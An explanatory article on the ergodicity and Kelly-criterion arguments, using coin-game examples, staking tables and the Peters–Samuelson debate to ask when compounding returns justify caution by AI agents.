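# When an AI agent's returns compound enough for ergodicity and Kelly arguments to apply

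## What do ergodicity and Kelly arguments claim?

Ergodicity and Kelly arguments are closely related, and both concern someone who takes the same kind of gamble repeatedly. According to both, a gamble can have a positive average result and still, in the long run, impoverish almost everyone who stakes too much on it. The Kelly argument, which grew out of information theory, gives a formula for how much to stake. The ergodicity argument grew out of statistical physics and explains why the average is misleading. Both use the same mathematics, which applies only when gains and losses multiply a sum that the gambler carries forward and stakes again.

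The *stock* is the quantity that carries over from one decision to the next, such as a bankroll, a firm's working capital or a compute budget. The *stake* is the part of the stock that the decision-maker risks in one decision. Returns are *additive* when the size of a gain or loss does not depend on the stock. A market stall that makes a profit of $50 on a dry day and loses $40 on a wet one has additive returns, because neither amount depends on the owner's bank balance. Returns are *multiplicative* when gains and losses are proportional to the stock, so results compound, as in a fund that reinvests everything it earns.

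Two different averages can describe such a process. The *expected value* is the sum of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. It is also called the ensemble average, because averaging across a very large number of parallel copies of the gamble would give the same figure. The *time-average growth rate* is the rate at which the stock grows on a single trajectory over a very long run. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over time on one trajectory equals its average over many parallel trajectories. If a quantity is not ergodic, the choice of average can matter a great deal.

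### A favourable game that almost everyone loses

*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) gives what has become the standard example. A player bets their entire wealth on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Each toss increases that wealth by 50% on heads or reduces it by 40% on tails, and the player bets the new total on the next toss.

Suppose the player starts with $100. After one round the stock is $150 or $60, with an average of $105. The *edge*, or expected profit per unit staked, is therefore five cents on the dollar. The expected value grows by 5% each round, which makes the game very attractive by that measure.

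After two rounds, the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, which matches 5% growth per round, but three of the four results are losses. One head and one tail leave $90 in either order, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. Over a long run, heads and tails come up about equally often, so a single player's stock is multiplied by about 0.9 every two rounds. The factor per round is √0.9, or roughly 0.949, a fall of 5.1%.

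Logarithms make this exact. If *h* of the first *n* tosses are heads, the stock has grown by a factor of 1.5^*h* × 0.6^(*n*−*h*), and its average logarithmic growth per round is

(*h*/*n*) ln 1.5 + (1 − *h*/*n*) ln 0.6.

As *n* increases, *h*/*n* approaches one half by the law of large numbers. For any player, the growth rate therefore converges with probability one to ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6 = ½ ln 0.9, or about −0.053 per round.

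The expected value rises while most players lose because a few players win very large amounts. After 100 rounds the expected value is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. More than half of the $13,150 comes from trajectories with 71 or more heads, which occur less than twice in 100,000 attempts. *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) simulates 150 trajectories of 1,000 rounds each. They scatter around the falling line of the time-average growth rate, and the rising line of the expected value describes none of their long-run behaviour. The expected value is an average over infinitely many players, and a single player doesn't share in the others' winnings.

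Fluctuations lower the time-average growth rate below the growth rate of the expected value, and the gap is called the *volatility drag*. In this game it is about ten percentage points a round. A certain gain of 5% each round would have the same expected value and no drag.

### How much to stake

So far the player has had to risk everything or stay out, and on those terms the time-average growth rate is a reason to stay out. Most real gamblers can hold something back. Let the player stake a fraction *f* of the stock in each round and keep the rest safe. Heads then multiplies the stock by 1 + 0.5*f*, and tails multiplies it by 1 − 0.4*f*. The expected logarithmic growth per round is

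*g*(*f*) = ½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*) + ½ ln(1 − 0.4*f*) = ½ ln(1 + 0.1*f* − 0.2*f*²).

The logarithm is largest where the expression inside it is largest. Setting that expression's derivative to zero gives 0.1 − 0.4*f* = 0, so *f* = 0.25, and the player should stake a quarter of the stock. At that stake the expression equals 1.0125, and the stock grows by a factor of √1.0125 per round, or about 0.6%.

This is an application of the *Kelly criterion*, the rule of staking the fraction of the stock that maximises the expected logarithm of the stock. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories introduced it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956). A textbook formula gives the same answer. *Efficient Multivariate Kelly Optimization Reveals Sigmoidal Scaling Laws* (Tepelyan and Lam, 2026) gives the Kelly fraction as *p* − (1 − *p*)/*b* for a bet that pays *b* dollars per dollar staked with probability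 *p* and otherwise loses the whole dollar. A loss in the coin game takes only 40 cents of each dollar staked, so the formula has to be applied to the amount at risk rather than the whole stake. A win pays 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 dollars per dollar at risk, and the formula puts 0.5 − 0.5/1.25 = 10% of the stock at risk. Because only 40% of the stake is at risk, the player must stake 10%/0.4 = 25% of the stock.

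The table shows what happens to a player who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds at various stakes.

| Stake, as a share of the stock | Growth of the expected value per round | Time-average growth per round | Expected stock after 100 rounds | Median stock after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50% | 0.40% | $165 | $149 |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.62% | $346 | $186 |
| 50% | 2.50% | 0% | $1,181 | $100 |
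| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% | $3,970 | $15 |
| 100% | 5.00% | −5.1% | $13,150 | $0.52 |

Each increase in the stake raises the expected value, but the median rises only up to the Kelly stake and then falls. For small stakes, *g*(*f*) is close to 0.05*f* − 0.1*f*². The first term is the benefit of the edge, which grows in proportion to the stake. The second is the volatility drag, which grows with the square of the stake and so must eventually overtake the benefit. In this game it does so at a stake of 50%. The stock eventually grows without limit at stakes below 50% and dwindles to nothing at stakes above it, even though the edge on each dollar is the same at every stake.

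Staking too much reduces growth more than staking too little by the same factor. A player who stakes half the Kelly fraction keeps about three quarters of the maximum growth rate, while one who stakes double the Kelly fraction has no growth. The Kelly stake itself is still risky, since about 31% of players who use it have less money after 100 rounds than they started with.

At a stake of zero, the slope of *g* equals the edge (0.05 here), so whenever the edge is positive, some small stake is better than none. For a player who can choose the amount, the Kelly argument is therefore a reason to make a favourable bet smaller, but never to refuse it. It supports refusing only when the smallest stake on offer is already too large.

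### The same coin without compounding

Suppose the game is changed so that heads pays $50 and tails costs $40, regardless of the player's stock. For a player with $100, the first round is the same as in the original game, but later rounds differ.

Each round adds $5 on average, with a standard deviation of $45. Over *n* rounds the total gain averages 5*n* dollars with a standard deviation of 45√*n* dollars, so the average gain grows faster than the spread. After 100 rounds the player expects to be $500 up, give or take $450, and after 10,000 rounds $50,000 up, give or take $4,500. The player's average gain per round has a standard deviation of 45/√*n* dollars, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. This time average therefore converges on $5, which is also the ensemble average, meaning the average across many players in any one round.

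Peters and Gell-Mann plotted both versions of the game for the same sequence of tosses. To come out ahead after 100 tosses, a player needs at least 45 heads in the additive game and at least 56 in the compounding game. The chance of being ahead at that point is about 86% in the additive game and 14% in the compounding game.

Larger bets need no correction either. If a second player doubles the bet, to win $100 or lose $80 on the same tosses, their lead over the first player always equals the first player's net winnings. The lead therefore also grows by an average of $5 a round and is almost certain to be positive after enough rounds. A bigger stake never lowers long-run growth, because a loss in one round doesn't shrink the gains available in the next.

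The comparison does assume that the player can keep playing. A player who starts with $100 and gets tails on the first three flips would be $20 in debt. If the player then has to leave the table, that is a *final loss*, a loss after which the operation cannot continue. This is a good reason for care, but it comes from the exit rule, not from compounding.

The stock itself is not ergodic in either the additive or the multiplicative game, since it drifts and spreads without settling down. The ergodic quantity is the change in dollars per round in the additive game and the change in the logarithm of the stock per round in the multiplicative game. The common shorthand that additive games are "ergodic" and multiplicative games are not is therefore slightly wrong. Under the ergodicity argument, an agent should first find the ergodic quantity and then maximise its expected value. This procedure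 gives ordinary expected-value maximisation when returns are additive and Kelly when they are multiplicative.

Kelly had already made the same distinction at the end of his 1956 paper, where he imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Kelly writes that this gambler should maximise expected value on each bet by putting the whole dollar on the event with the highest expectation. He limits the growth formula to gamblers who can reinvest their profits and vary the amount they place on different bets.

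### Where the arguments come from

Claude Shannon had defined the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information, and Kelly used gambling to show that this rate has a meaning even when nobody is encoding messages. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries baseball results before the betting closes but is sometimes wrong. If the wire is right 60% of the time and bets pay even money, a gambler who maximises expected capital bets everything on every game, and goes broke with probability one if the betting continues indefinitely. A gambler who maximises the growth rate instead stakes 20% of capital each time, which is the probability that the wire is right minus the probability that it is wrong, and capital grows by about 2% a bet. This maximum growth rate, measured in base-two logarithms, equals Shannon's transmission rate.

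The logarithm appears in Kelly's argument because the logarithms of successive growth factors add up, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. Kelly said it did not represent how much the gambler values money. He also conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler compares being broke with having a fortune.

In 1961, the statistician Leo Breiman proved in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* that the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, is best in the long run by two standards. As the target fortune becomes very large, no other strategy reaches it in a shorter expected time. And a strategy that does not come close to the Kelly rule in the long run ends up with a vanishing fraction of the Kelly player's fortune. Both results concern limits. For a short game with a fixed target, Breiman found that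 other strategies do better, though the Kelly rule is a good approximation.

The ergodicity argument in its present form begins with two papers by Ole Peters that appeared in journals in 2011. One of them, *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (Peters 2009, dated by its preprint), deals with investors who borrow to invest more than they own. Time-average growth peaks at a definite level of borrowing, whereas expected returns rise linearly with borrowing and so seem to favour as much of it as possible. The calculation assumes that the investor reinvests all gains and losses and neither withdraws nor adds money.

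The other takes up a puzzle from 1713, a lottery with an infinite expected payout for which people will pay only a few dollars. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli answered that money matters less to people the more of it they have, and he represented its usefulness by a logarithm. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011) reached a mathematically identical result from the time average, without assuming anything about psychology. On this account, an ensemble average is relevant to a decision only if many players pool their results or the average happens to match what one player experiences over time. The coin game followed in Peters's 2016 paper with Gell-Mann in the journal *Chaos*.

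Peters drew a much broader conclusion from this, that economics has misunderstood risk since the seventeenth century. Economists including Peter Wakker and Tong Wang reject that conclusion in a reply, which the Tinbergen Institute announced in *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020). Both sides accept the arithmetic of the coin game but disagree about what a rational player should conclude from it.

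### From gamblers to AI agents

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task by choosing one action after another, often with little supervision. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward that usually aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards. This expected sum is an ensemble average, taken over imaginary repetitions of the whole task. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* that the owner of a single deployed agent may care instead about how that one agent fares over a long time. In the coin game, staking the entire stock gives the highest expected return, but when they simulated ten agents that followed this policy, all ten ended with almost nothing.

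*KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark for long sequences of decisions, applies Kelly's objective to a betting agent, which seeks to maximise the expected logarithmic growth of its bankroll. It adds the requirement that the bankroll grows only if the agent's probabilities are more accurate than those implied by the market's prices. This requirement is easy to miss in a game with a fair coin, where everybody knows the odds.

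In discussions of AI, the argument is thus used as a reason for caution. It is attractive because it requires no theory of what the agent or its owner values, but it supports caution only where the agent's results affect how much it can stake next. Elsewhere, caution lowers expected earnings without increasing growth. In the additive coin game, an agent might cut its bets to a quarter because a quarter was the right answer in the compounding game. Over 1,000 rounds, it would expect to earn $1,250, compared with $5,000 from full bets.

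## What must be true of a task, and to what degree, for the argument to apply?

The rules of the coin game make it obvious that gains and losses compound. An agent's task is rarely so clear, and the same odds can justify very different stakes depending on what happens to the money between rounds. For the Kelly argument to apply in full, six things must be true:

1. A stock passes from each decision to the next.
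2. The stake can grow with the stock and still earn the same rate of return.
3. The agent reinvests its profits.
4. Nobody can undo or refund its losses.
5. There are many rounds.
6. More is always better, with no cap on the payoff and no fixed target.

Each can fail while the other five hold, and the best stake then changes, sometimes upwards and sometimes downwards.

### A stock carried forward at a constant rate of return

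Suppose an agent plays one round of the coin game every morning. Its *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, supplies $100 each morning and collects whatever is left in the evening. Each day the agent gains 50% or loses 40% of its stake, as in the compounding game, but it starts the next day with $100 again, so staking the full $100 earns the most on average, as in the additive game. Each day is an *episode*, a task run that carries nothing over from earlier runs. Quoting results in percentages is therefore no evidence that they compound.

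Even when the stock carries over, the agent may be unable to raise its stake in proportion. Suppose a bookmaker offers the coin game but accepts no more than $100 a round. This is a *capacity limit*, a ceiling on how much the agent can stake or earn at the same rate of return, however large its stock. The Kelly stake is a quarter of the stock, so the limit starts to bind at $400. A player who begins with $100 and stakes a quarter each time typically needs about 220 rounds to reach that level. Above it, a Kelly player and a player who maximises expected value both stake $100 a round and earn $5 on average, so the game has become additive. Real limits are often more gradual, in that doubling the stake less than doubles the profit, but they have the same effect, so compounding matters mainly while the stock is small.

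### Profits that stay in and losses that stay lost

Staking about a quarter of the stock each round gives the highest long-run growth, and it also gives the highest long-run income if an owner withdraws the profits. Suppose the owner takes out everything above $100 but never replaces losses. With a stake of a quarter, the stock fluctuates below $100 and the owner collects a little over 60 cents a round on average. That is roughly $100 times the Kelly growth rate of 0.62%, because the owner is withdrawing the growth that would otherwise have accumulated. If the player stakes everything, the stock dwindles to nothing and the income stops.

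If the owner also tops the account up to $100 after every loss, each round starts from $100, and the owner's average income after top-ups is $1.25 a round when staking a quarter of the account and $5 when staking all of it. Kelly's gambler, who had a dollar a week to bet, was in this position, and so is an agent whose principal takes the profits and covers the losses from a larger budget.

Being able to undo a loss also favours larger stakes. Suppose the player can cancel any toss that comes up tails, much as a software agent can sometimes restore a file from a backup. Tails then loses nothing, so the growth rate is ½ ln(1 + 0.5*f*), which is highest when the player stakes everything. Partial recovery can also be enough to justify staking everything. If tails loses a fraction *l* of the stake and heads still pays 50%, the Kelly fraction is (0.25 − 0.5*l*)/(0.5*l*). This is 25% for the original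 loss of 40%, and it reaches 100% when the player can limit the loss to 25% of the stake.

### Enough rounds for the growth rate to show

If the coin game lasts a single round, a player with $100 expects to finish with $101.25 at the Kelly stake and $105 at full stakes. No later round exists in which a smaller stock could hurt, so long-run growth gives no reason to hold back. (Someone who values money logarithmically would still stake a quarter, but that reason comes from their preferences.)

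The number of rounds needed depends on which mistake the player wants to avoid. Expected cumulative log growth scales with the number of rounds, while its standard deviation scales only with the square root of that number. The expected decline at full stakes exceeds one standard deviation after about 76 rounds, the expected growth at the Kelly stake after about 320, and the advantage of the Kelly stake over half that stake after about 1,300. An agent that makes a few dozen large decisions can therefore learn from the argument that staking everything is a mistake, but it can't expect to see any benefit from fine-tuning its stake around the Kelly fraction.

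### When the payoff has a cap

Haghani and Dewey (2016), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly finance and economics students and young professionals, $25 each to bet on a simulated coin. The players knew it would land heads 60% of the time. Bets paid even money, and players had half an hour, enough for about 300 flips. Nobody could take home more than $250, but players learned the size of this cap only when they placed a bet that would reach it.

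The Kelly stake here is 20% of the stock, or $5 on the first flip. Without a cap, this policy would have an expected value of about $3.2 million after 300 flips and a median of $10,504. The cap removes almost all of that gap, since a typical Kelly player passes $250 after about 115 flips. It also makes overstaking less harmful. Staking 40% of the stock, double the Kelly fraction, gives a slightly negative long-run growth rate, yet Haghani and Dewey estimated that about 70% of players who did this would reach the cap at some point and could then stop. Players with constant stakes between 10% and 20% would reach the cap about 95% of the time. The actual players did far worse, taking home $91 on average, and 28% went bust.

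*The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, by the independent writer Gwern, works out the best play for someone who knows the cap and wants the highest average payout. The calculation runs backwards from the end of the game, when no flips are left and the stock is worth its face value. With one flip left, each bet is worth the average of the two stocks it could lead to, and the player picks the bet with the highest average. Repeating this step gives the best bet for every combination of stock and flips remaining. The table shows the results for a player who holds $25.

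| Flips left | Best first bet | Share of the stock | Average payout with best play | Average payout with Kelly stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | 100% | $30 | $26 |
| 10 | $14 | 56% | $63 | $37 |
| 23 | $9 | 36% | $94 | $59 |
| 50 | $6 | 24% | $139 | $110 |
| 75 | $5 | 20% | $169 | $143 |
| 150 | $3 | 12% | $220 | $202 |

When few flips are left, the $250 cap is out of reach, so an extra dollar is worth about a dollar and large bets are best. A player with many flips left is almost sure to reach the cap eventually, so the main danger is going bust, and small bets avoid it. The best first bet therefore shrinks as the number of flips grows, and at around 75 flips it happens to equal the Kelly bet of $5. Kelly stakes do worst at around 23 flips, where they cost the player about $36 compared with perfect play. Over the full 300 flips they average about $236, against $246.61 for perfect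 play. The best constant stake in Gwern's simulations was 12%.

The player in this calculation maximises expected value throughout but still becomes cautious, because it plans over the whole game and takes the cap into account. It can be more or less cautious than the Kelly criterion recommends.

### Pass/fail goals and deadlines

Suppose an agent has $100, must have $200 after three more flips of the same 60/40 coin, and gains nothing from any smaller amount. If it bets Kelly stakes, it is certain to fail, because even three wins would bring it only to $172.80. Staking everything on the first flip succeeds 60% of the time. The best plan, which succeeds 64.8% of the time, is to stake $50 first. If the agent wins, it stakes $50 again, and if that second bet loses, it stakes everything on the last flip. If it loses the first flip, it stakes everything on each of the other two.

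A fixed target can even justify a bet with unfavourable odds, which the Kelly criterion always rules out. In the 1960s the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that the best way to reach a target at such odds is *bold play*, which means staking the whole stock each time, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. If a player wants to turn $100 into $200 with even-money bets that each win 40% of the time, a single $100 bet succeeds 40% of the time, whereas a series of $10 bets succeeds only 1.7% of the time. Small bets do worse because each dollar staked loses 20 cents on average, and a player making $10 bets stakes about $480 in total. *Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves that bold play remains best when bets of this kind take place in continuous time with a limit on playing time.

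*Timid Play is Optimal When the Trials are Favorable*, a set of teaching notes, shows that when the odds are favourable and time is unlimited, a player should instead make the smallest bet the house allows. With the 60/40 coin, a player who bets $1 at a time fails to turn $25 into $250 about once in 25,000 attempts. With $5 bets the failure rate is 13%. The $1 bets take more than 1,100 flips on average, so a player with a deadline may have to bet more.

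In *Reaching goals by a deadline*, Browne (1999) solved the corresponding problem for an investor who wants to maximize the probability of reaching a given level of wealth by a fixed date. The solution is closely connected to hedging a digital option, a contract that pays a fixed sum if a price ends above a set level and nothing otherwise. In *Hedging goals*, Krabichler and Wunsch (2023) extended this connection to investors who also care how far short of the goal they fall. This matters because few real goals are strictly pass/fail. For example, a business that falls one dollar short of a loan repayment is usually better off than one that has lost everything.

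Competition can also create a pass/fail goal, such as finishing ahead of a rival. Going all in can be right for a player who is behind on the last bet. One participant in an online discussion titled *kelly betting vs expectation maximization* suggests it for a bettor who cares only about finishing ahead, but over many rounds it is poor advice, because a player who goes all in every time will almost certainly be bankrupt while a Kelly rival's bankroll is still growing.

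### How much compounding is enough to change a decision?

A task can meet all six conditions and still compound too weakly to matter. Let *f* be the fraction of the stock staked, μ the edge, and *s* the standard deviation of profit per unit staked. For small edges, the time-average growth rate per round is approximately

*f*μ − *f*²*s*²/2.

This is the expected gain minus the volatility drag, and it is largest at *f*\* = μ/*s*², which Tepelyan and Lam give as the limit of the Kelly fraction when the edge is small. In the original coin game μ is 0.05 and *s* is 0.45, so the approximation gives 24.7%, close to the exact 25%. Dividing the drag by the expected gain gives a simple ratio:

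(*f*²*s*²/2) / (*f*μ) = *f*/(2*f*\*).

The drag is therefore half the expected gain at the Kelly stake and equal to it at twice that stake. A second useful number is how many rounds it takes for the mean to reach *e* (about 2.7) times the median, or typical, result. This is roughly 2/(*f*²*s*²). The table gives both numbers for the coin game.

| Stake, as a share of the stock | Drag as a share of expected gain | Rounds until the mean is *e* times the median |
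|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 99,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 4,000 |
| 10% | 20% | 1,000 |
| 25% | 50% | 160 |
| 50% | 100% | 40 |
| 100% | 200% | 10 |

Whether this changes the agent's decision depends on its options. If the only question is how much to stake on a favourable bet, the agent should calculate the ratio for the largest stake the task allows. Below 50%, that stake is smaller than the Kelly stake, so maximising growth and maximising expected value both lead the agent to stake as much as it can. Above 50%, maximising growth requires a smaller stake than maximising expected value. Above 100%, the largest stake would shrink the stock in the long run. Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems* discusses the 100% boundary as the critical fraction.

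If the agent instead chooses between a risky option and a safe one, the ratio is the share of the risky option's expected gain that it should be willing to give up for certainty. With 1% of the stock at stake in the coin game, the agent should prefer a sure gain only if it is at least 98% of that expected gain. Few agents can estimate their prospects to within 2%, so at this level the agent can ignore compounding. With 25% at stake, a sure gain of half the expected gain is as good as the risky option.

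Whether a stake is small depends on the Kelly fraction, which shrinks with the edge. If the edge in the coin game were 0.5% instead of 5%, with the same fluctuations, the Kelly fraction would be about 2.5% and a stake of 5% would cancel all growth. An agent can also stake too much by overestimating its edge. If it stakes 25% because it believes its edge is 5%, when it is really 2.5%, it is close to the point where growth stops. The stake must also include everything that depends on the same outcome, so twenty bets of 1% that all win or lose together amount to one bet of 20%.

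### Testing an agent's records for compounding

The principal may not know in advance whether a task compounds, but the agent's records can help. For every decision, the analyst needs the stock beforehand and the change that followed, leaving out deposits, withdrawals and resets. In the compounding coin game at full stakes, a stock of $100 changes by $50 or $40, and a stock of $1,000 changes by $500 or $400. In the additive game, the changes are $50 or $40 at any stock. The analyst can then plot the logarithm of the size of each change against the logarithm of the stock. A slope of one means the changes are proportional to the stock, and a slope of zero means they don't depend on it. A slope in between suggests partial compounding, and a line that rises and then flattens suggests a capacity limit.

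The test needs a stock that has varied widely. With 100 decisions and changes that follow a bell curve, the estimated slope has a standard error of about 1.1 if the stock has typically stayed within about 10% of its usual level. That is too large to tell a slope of zero from a slope of one. If the stock has typically doubled or halved, the standard error falls to about 0.16.

The slope can also reflect the agent's habits rather than the task. An agent that always bets $10 will have a slope of zero even if it could have bet 10% of its stock at the same odds. A second plot, of profit per dollar staked against stake size, helps to separate the two. If average profit per dollar is the same for large stakes as for small ones, the task allowed compounding, whether or not the agent compounded. The plot can't show whether this holds for stakes larger than any the agent has tried.

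Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, developed a more flexible method. They use it to modify the rewards on which an agent trains, but the same calculation can serve as a diagnostic. It starts from a single trajectory of the stock and plots the logarithm of each squared change against the stock at the time. A smooth curve through the points gives an estimate *v*(*u*) of the typical squared change when the stock is *u*. The method then constructs the transformation

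*h*(*x*) = ∫ d*u* / √*v*(*u*),

with the integral running up to *x*. After this transformation, fluctuations are about the same size at every level of the stock.

The shape of *h* shows what kind of returns the task has. If the size of changes doesn't depend on the stock, *v* is constant and *h* is a straight line, as in the additive game. If changes are proportional to the stock, *v* is proportional to *u*² and *h* is a logarithm, as in the compounding game. If *v* is proportional to *u*, *h* is a square root. This might be the case for a shop that grows by adding many independent customers, because their ups and downs partly cancel and the shop's fluctuations shrink relative to its size.

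The method is limited as a diagnostic because it evens out the size of fluctuations without checking that successive changes are independent. It also does not estimate the edge, so it can reveal compounding but not how much to stake. In a later tutorial, Baumann and colleagues add that in complex environments the right transformation may depend on the agent's situation and actions, whereas theirs depends only on the stock.

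No general measure yet fills these gaps. The 2023 paper mentions that physicists have proposed several measures of how far a process departs from ergodicity, but the 2026 tutorial lists a principled empirical measure as an open problem. Without one, nobody can say how non-ergodic the usual reinforcement learning benchmarks are. The two works also disagree about a simple case in which an agent moves at random between two states, earning +1 in one and −1 in the other. The 2023 paper classes these rewards as non-ergodic because the variance of their total grows without bound. But the average reward per step converges to zero, and a theorem in the 2026 tutorial implies that the rewards are ergodic if both states are equally likely at the start, which is correct under the definition that both works use.

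Even a good measure of non-ergodicity would not measure compounding, because rewards can become non-ergodic in other ways. Baumann and colleagues list several, including an environment that changes over time, separate regions that the agent cannot move between, and states from which it can never recover. One of their examples is a delivery robot that earns a fixed number of points per trip and runs a small risk of destruction each time it takes a shortcut through a crowd. Its rewards are non-ergodic, but it has no stock to divide into stakes, so it cannot use the Kelly criterion to choose a route.

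## Is compounding by itself a reason for caution?

Ole Peters argues that compounding gives a decision-maker a reason to bet less, because a person experiences only one sequence of outcomes, not the average across all possible sequences. The economist Paul Samuelson argued for decades that compounding gives no such reason, and that the Kelly criterion suits only people whose preferences are logarithmic or close to it.

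Samuelson's objection comes from expected utility theory, the standard economic account of rational choice under risk. A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, and the agent picks the gamble with the highest expected utility. The function's shape reflects the agent's attitude to risk. If it is linear, every extra dollar is worth the same, and the agent maximises expected value. If it is logarithmic, every doubling is worth the same, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 matters as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function, but the conditions don't determine which function it is.

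### One trajectory, or all the possible ones

Peters and Gell-Mann wanted to do without this function. On their account a decision-maker needs to specify only how wealth changes over time. The fullest statement of the view is *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* by Peters and Adamou (2018), which they revised in September 2026. Their agent chooses a wealth process *x* over an alternative *x*\* if, for any small probability ε, there is some length of time Δ*t* after which

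P(Δ*x* > Δ*x*\*) > 1 − ε,

where Δ*x* and Δ*x*\* are the changes in wealth over that time. In words, the agent picks the option that is almost certain to leave it richer if it waits long enough. To apply the rule, Peters and Adamou look for an increasing function of wealth whose growth rate is ergodic, such as the logarithm when returns compound. An agent that uses this function as its utility function behaves exactly like one that maximises growth.

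Peters and Adamou argue that the expected value has no bearing on what happens to the agent unless many players pool their results or the quantity is ergodic. Without either condition, they argue, it is an average over imagined worlds, only one of which will occur.

This argument misses the usual defence of expected utility, which doesn't depend on anyone receiving the average. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from conditions on single choices, such as the condition that adding the same chance of a third prize to two gambles shouldn't reverse the agent's preference between them. The disagreement is about whether outcomes that probably won't happen should still count in proportion to their probability. They do in expected utility theory, but the growth criterion ignores any set of outcomes whose probability shrinks to zero over time, however large their payoffs.

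### Ten double-or-nothing bets

Suppose an agent with $100 can make ten double-or-nothing bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. If it stakes everything every time, it has a 0.6% chance of winning all ten and ending with $102,400. Otherwise it ends with nothing. Its expected final balance is $619.

With the Kelly stake of 20%, a starting stock of $100 grows to an expected $148 and a median of $122. The agent finishes ahead 63% of the time. Even if it wins all ten bets, it ends with only $619, which is the average result of staking everything.

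Now suppose that each dollar buys one mosquito net, that every net does the same amount of good, and that far more people need nets than the agent could ever supply. If the agent's goal is to maximise the expected number of nets, it should stake everything, despite a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing. This holds even though the game is non-ergodic, which only means that the agent's own result will probably be far from the average. The expected value already takes that into account. Anyone who wants the agent to bet less has to argue that it has the wrong goal.

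Other utility functions lead to other stakes. The table shows the best stake for four of them.

| Utility of a stock of *x* | Best stake in every round | Expected stock after ten bets | Median stock after ten bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (linear) | 100% | $619 | $0 |
| √*x* | 38% | $210 | $101 |
| log *x* | 20% | $148 | $122 |
| −1/*x* | 10% | $122 | $116 |

These stakes would be the same whether the agent had one bet left or a thousand, which was central to Samuelson's case. A person with square-root utility should stake 38% in every round, and a longer run of bets doesn't move that stake towards Kelly's.

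Toda (2024), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, works through the same point for an investor. A fraction θ of the investor's wealth is in a risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ, and the rest earns a safe rate *r*. The investor's *relative risk aversion*, γ, is 0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic utility and 2 for −1/*x*. Maximising expected utility then means maximising

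*r* + (μ − *r*)θ − γσ²θ²/2,

which gives θ = (μ − *r*)/(γσ²). The length of the investment doesn't appear in the answer. Maximising growth gives the same formula with γ fixed at 1. If shares return five percentage points more than the safe rate and have a volatility of 16%, a growth-maximiser holds 195% of its wealth in shares, borrowing nearly as much as it owns. An investor with γ = 3 holds 65%. So the growth criterion isn't always the cautious choice. Many investors would find it reckless.

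The argument has a long history in finance. In 1976 Harry Markowitz suggested that analysts shouldn't show investors portfolios riskier than the growth-maximising one, because they are more volatile in the short term and grow less in the long run. Lawson (2022) writes in *Expected Growth Criterion* that many people at the time went further and claimed that the logarithm was the only rational utility function. Samuelson attacked that claim in 1971 and again in 1979.

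### What Breiman's theorem leaves open

The strongest mathematical support for Kelly is Leo Breiman's 1961 result on the long run. It assumes that the rounds are independent with the same odds and that players can stake any fraction of their wealth. If a Kelly player and a rival bet on the same outcomes, and the Kelly player's lead in expected log wealth grows without limit, the ratio of the Kelly player's wealth to the rival's tends to infinity with probability one. This holds for any rival who always stakes some other fixed fraction, because the lead grows by the same amount every round.

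The theorem doesn't give a number of rounds after which the Kelly player will be ahead. With the 60/40 coin, a rival who always stakes 30% is richer than the Kelly player 38% of the time after ten bets, about 31% after 100 and about 5% after 1,000. In *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023), simulated agents with different attitudes to risk choose from the same gambles. The growth-maximiser is more likely to be the richest after a longer run, but no finite run makes this certain.

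A reader pointed out in the comments on *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a post discussed below, that the number of rounds Kelly needs to beat a given rival depends on which percentile of the results is compared. Kelly wins at any given percentile, such as the median or the 99th, after enough rounds, but no number of rounds is enough for every percentile at once. After any finite number of rounds, the rival can still do better in a few very lucky outcomes, and these may be worth enough to outweigh all the rest.

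Reasoning about an infinite game can mislead when the number of bets is finite. If a player stakes everything on each bet, their expected stock is multiplied by 1.2 each round, so it grows without limit as the number of bets increases. Yet a player who goes on forever is certain to lose everything, so the expected value of the infinite game is zero. For any finite number of bets, even ten million, staking everything has the highest expected value.

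After any number of rounds, though, the expected ratio of a rival's stock to the Kelly player's is at most one, so the chance that the rival is at least *c* times as rich as the Kelly player is at most 1/*c*. The player who stakes everything in the ten-bet game reaches this limit exactly, with a one-in-165 chance of being 165 times as rich. This limit is an advantage of Kelly betting for anyone who wants to avoid falling far behind, but the ratio doesn't matter to an agent with a linear goal, which counts only dollars.

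### Is Kelly only about logarithmic utility?

Writers on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, debated this question in two 2021 posts. In *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*, SimonM argued that Kelly is about repeated bets. John Wentworth corrected this in a comment, noting that the bets must also be independent and their returns must multiply. His counterexample was high-frequency traders, many of whom face capacity limits that can keep their returns from multiplying.

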